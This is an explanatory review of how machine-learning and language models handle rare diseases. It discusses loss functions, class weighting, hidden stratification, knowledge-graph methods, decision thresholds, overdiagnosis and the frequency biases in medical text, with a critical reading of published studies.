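Sometimes a model gives a rare disease a low probability because the probability really is low. If a disease has a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, then 100 people in a population of a million patients have it. For that population, the table compares a detector that has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity with a model that never diagnoses the disease.

| | Detector | Model that never diagnoses the disease |
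|---|---|---|
| Patients found | 99 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 0 |
| Total errors | 10,000 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99.99% |
| Total cross-entropy | 571 | 1,021 |

The useless model scores better on accuracy by a wide margin, but the detector scores better on cross-entropy, a proper loss. The values in the last row hold if the detector outputs the true probability of disease (0.98% after a positive result and about one in a million after a negative one) and the useless model outputs 0.01% for everyone.

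This is somewhat reassuring about training, but the improvement is only 0.00045 per patient. A developer who compares two versions of a model by their average loss over hundreds of diseases could easily overlook it, or choose the version that does slightly better on influenza. Frequency weighting can therefore worsen performance on rare diseases through the developer's choices, even when minimizing the loss would improve it.

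A probability of 0.98% is still 98 times the prevalence. If the 10,098 flagged patients took a second test that was equally accurate and independent of the first, about half of those who tested positive again would have the disease. Doctors often diagnose rare diseases this way, by adding evidence in steps.

A larger share of alarms is correct when a condition is more common. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* estimates that if 1% of patients had a collapsed lung, 12.5% of the alarms from a detector with a specificity of 0.97 would be correct. A radiologist would look at about eight flagged X-rays for each real case. The developers thought that acceptable for sorting overnight X-rays, but warned that too many false positives could lead radiologists to ignore the tool.

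### Showing only the top answer

Even when a model estimates a rare disease's probability correctly, the doctor may miss the disease if the software displays only the most likely diagnosis. For example, a model might give three common diseases probabilities of 30%, 27% and 23%, and a rare one 20%. The doctor would see only the first, although a 20% chance of the rare disease would often justify a test.

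A fixed threshold can also make a system miss rare diseases. In the 2026 chest X-ray contest, the winning system ranked images well on the 30 known labels, but Dong and colleagues report that at the contest's threshold of 0.5 it detected, on average, only 29.6% of the images with a given label. The third-placed system detected 50.5%, despite a lower AUC. Many of the images the winner missed probably ranked well but scored below the threshold.

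Other models don't rank the right disease first often enough for any threshold to help. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested several diagnostic systems on the findings in 2,000 records of patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses. The systems included eight small language models that a hospital could run on its own computers. For diseases that affect at least 1 person in 100,000, these models named the right disease first about 40% of the time, but for rarer diseases the best of the eight did so only 4.6% of the time.

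Letting such a model abstain doesn't solve this. If the model's first answer is right for a share $p$ of all patients, and it answers for a share $c$ of them, its accuracy on the cases it answers can't exceed

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

With $p = 4.6\%$ and $c = 10\%$, the limit is 46%, even if the model knew exactly which of its answers were right.

The drop from 40% to 4.6% exaggerates the effect of rarity somewhat, because a few diseases account for many of the patients. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the gap shrank to between twofold and sixfold. They also considered whether the models had been trained on less text about the rarer diseases. The gap remained when they compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, but there were too few matched pairs to rule that explanation out.

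### Dangerous subtypes under a broad label

A disease can have plenty of training cases while its most dangerous form has few. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use *hidden stratification* for data in which one label covers several distinct kinds of case and nobody has recorded which is which. Overall scores can then conceal a failure. If every subtype has the same comparison patients, the overall AUC is an average weighted by each subtype's share $w_s$ of the cases:

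$$\text{AUC} = \sum_s w_s\, \text{AUC}_s$$

A model that guesses on a subtype with 2% of the cases, and has an AUC of 0.95 on the rest, still scores 0.941.

The group's most worrying example is a chest X-ray network trained by the CheXNet method. A radiologist who looked through its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The group then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the network could do well partly by recognising the treatment. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, and it was the kind the network detected worse. (With shares of 80% and 20%, the formula gives 0.91, so the comparison images probably differed between the analyses.)

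Rarity only partly explains why diseases are missed. A hip-fracture detector found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. It found 95.7% of an even rarer type, with 29 cases, which was not significantly worse than its overall rate. In a collection of limb X-rays, the network had an AUC of 0.98 on images with metal hardware but only 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, even though joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases and metal hardware only 11%. Joint wear is often subtle, whereas metal is easy to see, and the original labels had called only 60% of the joint disease images abnormal.

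Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such subtypes automatically, by grouping test images with similar features inside the network. This worked quite well for collapsed lungs. In the group with few errors, 84% of the images had drains, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. On the limb X-rays, the method failed to separate the subtypes.

The problem is still unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures don't always match the information hospitals record about their images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a weakness in grouping images by a network's features. The features may no longer contain the difference that causes the errors, because training tends to remove differences that are irrelevant to the label, such as how a scanner processes an image.

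### Long-tailed chest X-rays

Researchers call a dataset *long-tailed* when a few labels have most of the cases and many labels have very few. The 2026 contest tested methods for handling this imbalance on 1,400 X-rays whose labels radiologists had reviewed. Teams tried several kinds of reweighted loss and resampling. The contest scored them by *average precision*, which is high when the model ranks the images that show a finding above those that don't.

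| Frequency of the finding | Winner | Second team | Third team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.695 |
| 1–10% | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.424 |
| 0.1–1% | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.435 |
| Below 0.1% | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.381 |

Dong and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that performance consistently falls as findings become rarer and that reweighting and resampling remain insufficient. Most of the fall happens between the first two rows, and the third team did slightly better on findings in the 0.1–1% group than on those in the 1–10% group. Average precision also depends on frequency. Random guessing scores roughly 0.2 on a finding present in 20% of images and 0.002 on one present in 0.2%, so some of the difference between rows comes from the measure. Because the contest compared complete systems, it can't show how any of them would have done without reweighting.

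The scores in the bottom row are mostly noise. One of its six findings is hydropneumothorax, which is air and fluid together around the lung. The winner scored 1.000 on it, and the next three teams scored 0.013, 0.003 and 0.167. When only one test image shows a finding, average precision is 1 divided by that image's rank. The scores are consistent with there being one such image, which the winner ranked first, the second team about 77th and the fourth team sixth. A test set of 1,400 images can hardly measure performance on anything this rare.

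How visible a finding is also seems to matter. The winner scored 0.899 on signs of earlier surgery through the breastbone but 0.129 on lung masses, although neither finding was in the most frequent group. No team scored higher than 0.129 on masses, which can be an early sign of cancer.

### Adding knowledge instead of weight

Researchers often know more about a rare disease than a hospital's records contain. Geneticists may have described only a dozen patients, but their descriptions include the typical findings and the responsible gene. *Few-shot learning*, which means training a model on very few examples of each class (typically one to five), often starts from such descriptions when it is used for rare diseases.

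*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes a simple way to create training cases for rare diseases. The developers turned each disease's entry in a knowledge base into one "standard case", a list of ones and zeros showing which findings the entry includes. They then made more cases by blending two existing ones, or by replacing some findings with vaguer or unrelated terms. The altered cases should help the model handle the incomplete and imprecise notes found in real clinics.

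Zitnik Lab's *Few shot learning for rare disease diagnosis* (2025) announced the journal publication of a more elaborate system, SHEPHERD. From a patient's findings and a list of their mutated genes, it ranks the genes by how likely each is to be the cause. SHEPHERD relies on a *knowledge graph*, a network of 105,220 genes, findings, diseases and biological processes with about a million links between them. The model first learns to give each item a position in an abstract space, so that it can predict the links from the positions. It then learns to place each patient near the gene responsible for the disease. There were too few real patients for this step, so the developers simulated more than 40,000, covering over 2,000 rare diseases.

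Researchers tested SHEPHERD on 465 real patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whom ordinary testing has failed to diagnose. The patients had 299 different diseases, 83% of which occurred in only one patient. On experts' shortlists, which averaged 13 genes, SHEPHERD ranked the right gene first 40% of the time and in the top five 85% of the time. On longer lists from automatic filtering, which averaged 244 genes, it ranked the right gene first 21% of the time and in the top ten 48% of the time. Its performance had little correlation with how common the disease was, which is encouraging for a method meant to depend less on frequency.

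One patient had a developmental disorder due to *PRKAR1B*, a gene that nobody had linked to a disease. The graph connected the gene to 21 findings, none of which the patient had. SHEPHERD still ranked the gene third on the experts' list and fourth on the long list by following indirect links through other genes and findings.

However, simulated patients contain only what their designers already knew, and real patients often don't match the descriptions. On average, only 28% of a test patient's findings had any known link to the responsible gene. All 465 patients were eventually diagnosed, so those who are still undiagnosed may be harder to diagnose. SHEPHERD did about as well as the best component of Exomiser, an established program that compares findings without deep learning, so much of the benefit may come from the curated knowledge rather than the neural network. Later systems have improved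 on SHEPHERD. On another group of patients, *PhenoKG* (2025) reports a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right gene's rank) of 24.6% for its system, which also learns from a knowledge graph, compared with 19.0% for SHEPHERD.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison also suggests that knowledge of the diseases matters most. Their ranking program only measures how much a patient's findings overlap with each of 8,553 disease profiles. It put the right disease first for 25.6% of patients with the rarest diseases, far more than the small language models did. The best large language model reached 22.4%, but the difference between it and the ranking program could be due to chance.

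In these knowledge bases, a disease has the same profile whether it affects ten people or ten million, so common diseases aren't ranked higher for being common. That suits a test in which every patient has a rare disease. In a general clinic, the same program could rank a one-in-a-million syndrome above influenza because it fits a fever and a rash slightly better. To be useful there, the program would have to account for prevalence, but it might then give the syndrome a probability of only 1% even in a patient whose findings fit it well.

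## Should the stakes of an error be built into training?

When a program correctly gives a rare syndrome a probability of 1%, the doctor still has to decide whether 1% justifies a test. That depends on how much harm a missed case would do, which most training objectives leave out. Challen and colleagues illustrate this "insensitivity to impact" with a study that compared a skin-lesion classifier with dermatologists. Both had trouble telling harmless moles from melanomas, but the dermatologists erred on the side of caution and called more of the lesions malignant, which lowered their measured accuracy. They were not as cautious about conditions where a mistake mattered less. A classifier trained only for accuracy gains nothing from such caution, because its score goes up if it labels two more moles correctly by missing one melanoma.

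Challen and colleagues recommend training clinical systems on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms as well as on the right answers. Feng, Harte and colleagues (2024) repeat this advice in *The risks of artificial intelligence*, a review from oral medicine. However, recent experiments suggest that it can backfire, and that developers may do better to leave the consequences out of training and account for them when using the finished model's probabilities.

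### When an improbable disease deserves a test

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has a disease, $C_{FP}$ the harm of acting on a healthy patient and $C_{FN}$ the harm of failing to act on an ill one. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is better when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

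If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Testing for a disease can therefore be worthwhile even when the patient almost certainly doesn't have it. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, a positive result raised the probability to 0.98%, so a doctor who weighs the errors this way would be nearly indifferent about a second test.

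How probable a suspected disease must be before a clinician acts on it depends on the action. A blood test does a healthy patient much less harm than chemotherapy, so it can be justified at a lower probability. A model that outputs true probabilities can be used for both decisions, but a model trained with one fixed weighting of missed cases against false alarms suits only one of them, unless someone corrects its outputs.

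When there are several possible diagnoses, no single threshold applies, so the doctor has to compare the expected value of each answer. Suppose correctly naming pneumonia is worth 99 times as much as correctly naming anything else. If pneumonia has a probability of 0.5% and the most likely alternative has 40%, pneumonia is still the better answer, because its expected value is 99 × 0.005 = 0.495 and the alternative's is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

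### Four ways of weighting the loss

The simplest way to build in stakes is a *class weight*, as in CheXNet. With cross-entropy, the loss for a patient with label $y$ becomes

$$-w_y \log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer.

Developers often choose class weights to balance a dataset, without thinking about stakes, but the weights still determine how much a missed case counts relative to a false alarm. For a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, balanced weights count one missed case as much as 9,999 false alarms. If a clinic then acts on every output above 0.5, it acts on everyone whose true probability of disease exceeds 1 in 10,000, which is everyone at above-average risk.

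*Focal loss* gives more weight to cases that the model finds difficult:

$$-\alpha_y\,(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Here $\alpha_y$ is an ordinary class weight, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on difficult cases. With $\gamma = 2$, a case whose correct answer already has a probability of 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual loss, and a case at 0.1 keeps 81%. This gives more relative weight to a rare disease that the model predicts poorly, but also to wrong labels. If the records wrongly list a patient with Fabry disease as a negative case, that case would count most heavily just when the model had begun to recognise the disease. Azhir and colleagues consider focal loss helpful for moderate imbalance, but not for a prevalence far below 1%. Focal loss also distorts the predicted probabilities. With $\gamma = 2$ and equal class weights, the output that minimises the expected loss for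 a patient with a true probability of 1% is about 15%.

*Distributionally robust optimisation* replaces the average loss with a worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(P)} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

$P$ is the mix of patients in the training data and $\mathcal{U}(P)$ is a set of alternative mixes. If each alternative consists of a single group of patients, training targets the group with the highest current loss, even if that group has ten members.

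This protection can make predictions worse for most patients. In the earlier example of a model too simple to single out drug reactions, ordinary training produced an estimated 10.5% chance of lung failure for everyone, although the true chance was 10% for most patients and 60% for the 1 in 100 with a reaction. Counting each drug reaction 99 times raises the estimate to 35%. Worst-group training raises it to 50%, where both groups have the same average loss, but this overstates the risk fivefold for the 99% of patients without a reaction. Azhir and colleagues also think that worst-group training may be too conservative for clinical use, because it can greatly reduce performance on common conditions. The method also requires someone to define the groups, which is impossible for a subtype that nobody has noticed.

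Azhir and colleagues prefer an objective that states its priorities openly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

The weight $w(x,y)$ is a baseline plus separate terms for the risk of death, for what medicine might learn from the case, and for fairness to underserved groups. The paper also warns of a "reverse" fallacy, in which a model gets better at rare cases by getting worse at common ones. To prevent this, it proposes minimising the loss on common cases plus $\lambda$ times the loss on rare ones, while keeping performance on common cases above a fixed threshold. Both the weight and this objective are proposals, and the paper reports no model trained with either.

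If $w$ depends only on the patient's features $x$, such as age, it has the same effect as changing how often patients with those features appear in the training data. With a proper loss, this matters only when limited data or capacity forces the model to trade accuracy on some patients for accuracy on others. If $w$ depends on the diagnosis $y$, it distorts the predicted probabilities as class weights do. A weight for the risk of death will usually depend on the diagnosis, so this objective would inflate the probabilities of deadly diseases.

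### Pneumonia at 99 to 1

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained with the stakes built in does better when judged by those stakes. They used the same collection of chest X-rays as CheXNeXt, keeping only the 91,324 images with exactly one label, which could be "No Finding". They trained the same type of network as CheXNeXt to choose among the labels. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images.

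In one version, the training loss gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other label. In the other, the group trained the network without weights and adjusted its probabilities afterwards, using the formula for the best output under a weighted loss, here extended to several labels:

$$p_y = \frac{w_y\,q_y}{\sum_k w_k\,q_k}$$

where $q_y$ is the unweighted network's probability for label $y$. If it gives pneumonia 1%, the adjusted probability is

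$$\frac{99 \times 0.01}{99 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} = 50\%$$

With this adjustment, the weighted loss is a fair test of both versions. The group trained each version five times, for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and scored it on separate test images after every epoch.

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than including them in training, even though the weighted training was meant to reduce that loss. The version with weights in training reached 0.805 at its best epoch, and the version with weights applied afterwards reached 0.749, 7% lower. The second version had the lower loss at every epoch and in every run.

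The group repeated the experiment with three other findings. In the table, utility is the value of the final diagnoses when the weighted finding counts 99 times as much as any other, so higher is better.

| Weighted finding | Share of training images | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
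| Cardiomegaly | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

The gain was smallest for infiltration, the most common of the four. For the other three, but not for infiltration, every run that applied the weights afterwards beat every run that applied them in training. Weights that balanced all the labels also did worse when applied in training (0.723) than afterwards (0.696). Applying the weights afterwards cut the loss by 27% and 15% on two sets of everyday photographs, with a different type of network.

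Developers still can't ignore the stakes of an error. When the group scored the unweighted network's probabilities without adjusting them, the results were worse than with weighted training.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result with an idea from the economics of incentives. During training, the network must both learn what distinguishes the images and choose an output based on what it has learned. Weighting the loss corrects the choice, but it also changes how much the loss falls when the network learns something new.

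Suppose a network can only estimate a 30% chance of pneumonia for a certain set of X-rays. A new feature would let it split them into two equal groups, with chances of 10% and 50%. Under ordinary cross-entropy, learning the feature lowers the average loss on these images by 0.102. If pneumonia cases are instead weighted 99 to 1 over the others, with the weights scaled to average 1, the best output is already 0.98 before the split, and the two groups get 0.92 and 0.99 after it. The loss falls by only 0.008, about a thirteenth as much, so training gives the network little incentive to learn the feature. Autor and colleagues argue that making all the weights larger wouldn't help, because in practice the developer would have to take smaller training steps to compensate.

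This account is plausible but incomplete. With errors weighted 99 to 1, a doctor would act whether the risk was 10% or 50%, so it makes sense for the weighted loss to discount that distinction. Near the 1% threshold, where the decision does change, the weights slightly increase the reward for learning. Splitting a group with a 1% risk into subgroups at 0.2% and 1.8% lowers the weighted loss by 0.0041 and the ordinary loss by 0.0037. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities. Their explanation therefore requires that features the network learns from distinctions in the middle of the range later help it near the threshold. That may well be true of neural networks, but the experiment doesn't test it.

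Noise could also explain the result. The training set contained only about 190 images of pneumonia, and a 99-to-1 weighting gave them nearly a quarter of the total weight, so the peculiarities of those patients could affect the whole network. The group rejects a related explanation from regression theory because it predicts that the unweighted network should perform better even without adjustment. But noise could have damaged what the weighted network learned and still left its outputs better suited to the weighted loss than the unweighted network's unadjusted outputs.

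Whatever the cause, the practical advice is to try training without weights first and make the adjustment afterward. The gain will vary. The theory predicts no difference for a network that learns perfectly, and earlier work by the same group on a yes-or-no pneumonia detector found only a small difference. CheXNeXt gives each finding its own yes-or-no output, so its weights may have done it little harm. The experiments also didn't include anything as rare as a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000.

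A hospital that already has a weighted model can reverse the adjustment by dividing each output by its weight and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. This turns an output of 0.92 back into a probability of about 10%, but it can't supply anything the network failed to learn.

### Using clinical measures to pick a model

In *Beyond validation loss*, Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026) improved two models by optimising for clinical requirements, but they kept the usual training loss. Developers normally train many versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest loss on a *validation set*, a set of cases held back from training. Delahunt and colleagues instead used measures closer to what the clinic needed to choose which version to keep. Their result therefore does not show that the stakes of an error should be built into training.

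The first model supported a test for *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm. A device films a patient's blood and looks for moving larvae, but larvae can't move in clotted blood, so a clotted sample can produce a dangerous false negative. The model therefore checks for clotting. It scores one still image from each of seven videos and combines the scores into a result for the patient. When the group chose the model's settings by their AUC over single images, improving that AUC did not improve the AUC over patients. Choosing the settings by the AUC over patients made the patient-level results much more accurate, while performance on single images stayed about the same.

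The second model detected twins in ultrasound videos recorded by people without specialist training. The project required a specificity of at least 90%, so most of the ordinary AUC, which covers every specificity, was irrelevant. The validation loss was lowest after epoch 22, but sensitivity at 90% specificity rose until epoch 29, and the AUC restricted to specificities above 90% rose until epoch 39. A developer who stopped training at the lowest validation loss, as is usual, would have stopped before the model performed best at the specificities the project required.

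These findings are consistent with those of Autor and colleagues because the clinical measures never entered the training loss. They were used only to choose among trained versions of the model, much as an adjusted probability affects only the final decision. Delahunt and colleagues also advise against replacing a loss over images with one over patients. There are fewer patients than images, sometimes by a factor of thousands, so a loss over patients guides training much more coarsely. Their ultrasound model used class weights to balance twins and single babies, though Autor and colleagues' results suggest that it might have done slightly better without the weights.

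The evidence for the size of the benefit is weak because Delahunt and colleagues report results on the same validation sets they used to choose the models. A model chosen for its sensitivity in one group of patients will score well on sensitivity in that group. A separate test set would show how much of the gain holds for other patients.

A clinical measure can also hide poor performance on a small group of patients. Twins are hard to detect before about 80 days of pregnancy, and the model version from epoch 35 gave these early cases very low scores, which helped it separate the rest. Delahunt and colleagues treat the early cases as lost causes. That may be reasonable if the clinic can scan the mother again later, but a patient with an atypical form of a rare disease may not get a second chance. Choosing a model version by a clinical measure is also noisy for rare diseases. If a validation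 set contains 10 patients with the disease, detecting one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by 10 percentage points.

### Ranking diseases by what they explain

Weights and thresholds change how a doctor uses the probability of a disease. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019) argues that a list of possible diagnoses shouldn't rank diseases by probability at all. One of its examples is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among elderly smokers, so it may have a high posterior probability, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. Angina, which is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart, would explain them better.

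The group proposes two measures of how well a disease explains a patient's symptoms. *Expected disablement* is the number of current symptoms that would disappear if a doctor could cure only that disease:

$$E_{\text{dis}}(D) = \sum_{S'} \lvert S_+ \setminus S'_+ \rvert \; P\big(S' \mid \mathcal{E},\, do(D=0)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is everything known about the patient, $S_+$ is the set of symptoms present, and $S'_+$ is the set that would be present after the imagined cure, written $do(D=0)$. The sum runs over all possible results $S'$ of the cure. *Expected sufficiency* is the number of symptoms that would remain if a doctor could remove every cause except that disease.

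Suppose the smoker has a 50% chance of emphysema and a 30% chance of angina. Curing emphysema would remove none of the three symptoms, so its expected disablement is 0. Curing angina, if the smoker has it, would remove 2.5 symptoms on average, so its expected disablement is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, and it moves to the top of the list.

Such a calculation needs a model of causes, because the effect of a cure can't be predicted from correlations alone. The group used a network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms, with probabilities taken from doctors and epidemiological data. In this network, each disease a patient has independently has a fixed chance of causing a given symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one disease causes it.

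Richens and colleagues tested the measures on 1,671 cases written by a separate panel of doctors. Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases and could list several diseases for each. The algorithms had to give lists of the same length. The true disease was on the doctors' lists 71.4% of the time, on the probability-ranked lists 72.5% and on the lists ranked by expected sufficiency 77.3%. Lists ranked by expected disablement did almost as well. The algorithms all used the same disease model, so the improvement over probability ranking came only from how they ranked the diseases.

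For rare diseases, the new ranking placed the true disease higher than the probability ranking did in 103 of 353 cases (29.2%) and lower in 9. For very rare diseases, it placed the true disease higher in 69 of 210 cases (32.9%) and lower in 4. These percentages include any rise in position, even from ninth place to eighth, so they are not gains in accuracy. The average position of a very rare disease improved from 5.45 to 4.38. Over all the cases, the new ranking put the true disease first 2.5% more often, which is the result that matters most if the software shows only one answer.

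The gain on rare diseases probably comes from removing common diseases that the patient is likely to have but that don't explain the symptoms. Both measures still depend on the probability of the disease, so a rare disease has to explain more of the symptoms to rank as high as a common one. Neither measure includes stakes, so a deadly disease with a 1% probability of explaining the symptoms will still rank low, although it may deserve a test.

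The test also favoured the new measures. Each written case started from a disease and described the symptoms it would produce, so the correct answer was always a cause of the symptoms. Real patients also have diseases unrelated to their complaint. If the smoker does have emphysema, a doctor would want to know, and the probability ranking is better suited to finding it.

All three researchers worked for Babylon Health, a London company that had a commercial interest in the result. Lovell, in *Babylon study finds new AI with ‘imagination’ is more effective than GPs*, reported that the company's symptom checkers had until then relied on the older, correlational method. The study appeared in a journal as *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), and two corrections followed. The *Publisher Correction* (2020) says that the source data file was changed shortly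 after publication to remove sensitive intellectual property. The *Author Correction* (2021) amended the statement of competing interests and two results tables, one in the article and one in the supplement. It also announced a public release of the data, which had been available only on request. The figures above come from the 2019 preprint, in which the results for very common diseases add up to 153 cases although the table lists 131. The totals for rare and very rare diseases are consistent. Still, a replication with real patients by researchers outside the company would be more convincing than any of these numbers.

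### Overtesting and overdiagnosis

Weighting rare diseases heavily in training can also harm patients who don't have them. A hypothetical blood test catches every case of a disease but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. Everyone with a positive result has a biopsy, and 1% of biopsies cause a serious complication. If a clinic tests 10,000 people who each have a 1% chance of the disease, it finds about 100 patients and causes about 5 complications among the healthy. If each person's chance is 1 in 10,000, it finds about one patient and still causes about 5 complications among the healthy.

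The threshold formula can account for this if the weight given to a false alarm reflects everything that follows from it, but developers may count only the price of the first test. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%. A clinic that uses a ratio of 99 to 1 sets it at 1%, and testing people whose probability of disease is between 1% and 10% then does more harm than good on average. Azhir's requirement that performance on common cases stay above a baseline limits some of this harm, but the baseline would have to include false alarms among people with common diseases.

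Weighting many rare diseases at once can also make a model's outputs misleading. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of influenza, and the other 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 rare diseases. If each rare disease has a weight of 99, influenza's output falls to 8%. That is still far higher than the output for any other single disease, but a doctor who read the outputs as probabilities would think the patient almost certainly had something rare. Challen and colleagues note that extra weight on certain cases can produce a model that is good for screening but poor for diagnosis. Keeping the true probabilities and applying the stakes separately avoids this.

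*Overdiagnosis*, in the strict sense, means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient, such as a cancer that grows too slowly to matter. (Challen and colleagues use the word for false positives.) No class weight can prevent overdiagnosis, because the patient does have the disease, so the diagnosis matches the label and lowers the loss.

The threshold can take it into account, though. Let $h$ be the share of cases that would cause harm if left alone, and assume that treating a harmless case is as bad as treating a healthy person. Acting then makes sense only when

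$$p > \frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed harmful case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, and only a fifth of cases would do harm if missed, the threshold for flagging a patient rises from 1% to about 5%. That share, $h$, is hard to estimate for a rare disease. Doctors may know the disease only from a dozen severe cases, because people with a mild form never saw a specialist. A model that prompts wider testing would start to find the mild cases.

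## Do language models escape the fixed list of diseases?

The last layer of a language model has a list of word fragments, called *tokens*, instead of a list of diagnoses. The model can spell almost any disease name from these tokens, so a doctor who describes a patient to a chatbot may get back the name of a disease that affects a dozen families. Spelling out names removes one limit of the closed label set. But the training objective still influences which names the model writes, and the usual tests give no credit for answering that no known disease fits.

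### Predicting the next word

As *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* explains, developers first train these models on large volumes of text to predict the next word. For a text of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Language models are also trained with cross-entropy, with the next token as the label. The softmax divides probability among individual tokens, but a disease name usually takes several, and the number of possible sequences is practically unlimited. A model trained before December 2019 could not have learned the name "COVID-19", but it could have written "a new viral pneumonia", because people had used such words about earlier outbreaks. A language model can therefore describe a disease as new, which a classifier with three outputs can't do.

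Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and often on ratings of its own answers by people or other software. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* says that the first phase of training gives a higher probability to text that is common in the training data, and the second to text that suits a dialogue. Neither phase directly measures whether a patient got the right diagnosis.

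Some medical developers do reward the diagnosis, using *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries actions and training favours the ones that earn more reward. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) applies it to Deep-DxSearch, a system that looks up similar cases and medical sources before it answers. Ordinary training on worked examples improved results on familiar data but often worsened them on a rare-disease group from another source, apparently because the model had memorised specific links between symptoms and diseases. The search strategy learned by reinforcement transferred better.

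Exam accuracy is a common way to judge the finished model. *Towards building multilingual language model for medicine* reports that extra training on medical text raised one model's multiple-choice score from 62.79% to 67.75%. Scores have since come close to the maximum. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of questions from Japan's national medical examination.

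An exam score is only a proxy for clinical skill. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect scores overall, but the remaining errors were concentrated in questions about probability and knowledge that is still changing. Different companies' models also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model may be a poor check. Exam questions also usually supply the relevant findings, whereas a doctor has to collect them. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports that Rao and colleagues tested 21 models in 2026 and found their reasoning still limited at initial diagnosis.

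### What gets written about

A model that predicts text well learns how often people write about a disease, which can differ greatly from how often patients have it. Let $\pi_d$ be the prevalence of disease $d$ and $r_d$ the amount of text written per patient. For two diseases $a$ and $b$ and a set of findings $x$, a perfect predictor of the text would have the odds

$$\frac{P_{\text{text}}(a\mid x)}{P_{\text{text}}(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_a\,P(x\mid a)}{\pi_b\,P(x\mid b)} \times \frac{r_a}{r_b}$$

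The first fraction gives the true odds, and the second is the distortion. If $a$ is 10,000 times as common as $b$, but the findings fit $b$ 20 times as well, the true odds are 500 to 1 in favour of $a$. If doctors also publish 1,000 times as much text per patient about $b$, the distorted odds are 2 to 1 in favour of $b$. Case reports shift the odds towards $b$ because doctors write them about unusual patients.

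The same formula can work against a rare disease. If two syndromes are equally rare, but one has an old name and thousands of papers while the other has only a dozen, the model will favour the better-known one. Later training and the wording of the question change these odds, so the formula describes a tendency from the first phase of training and can't be used to predict what a finished chatbot will answer.

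There is evidence of both missed rare diseases and false alarms. The small models that Jiang and colleagues tested did far worse on the rarest diseases than on less rare ones. The best figures on false alarms come from *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which collected 157,525 cases, about 27% of them rare diseases. Its screening model, RareAlert, estimates from a patient's history and physical examination whether the disease is rare. It had an AUC of 0.917, a sensitivity of 0.778 and a specificity of 0.935, and 82% of its alarms were correct.

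That last figure depends on the 27%. Chen and colleagues put the share of people with any rare disease at 3.5% to 5.9%. In a clinic with 10,000 patients, 5% of them with a rare disease, RareAlert would find 389 of the 500, miss 111, and wrongly flag about 618 of the others. Most of its errors would then be false alarms, and only 39% of its alarms would be correct. The threshold is partly responsible, since the group chose it to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which ignores prevalence. The test may also have been easier than clinical practice. The cases came from published case reports and hospital records, so if the rare ones came mostly from the reports, a model could partly identify them by writing style.

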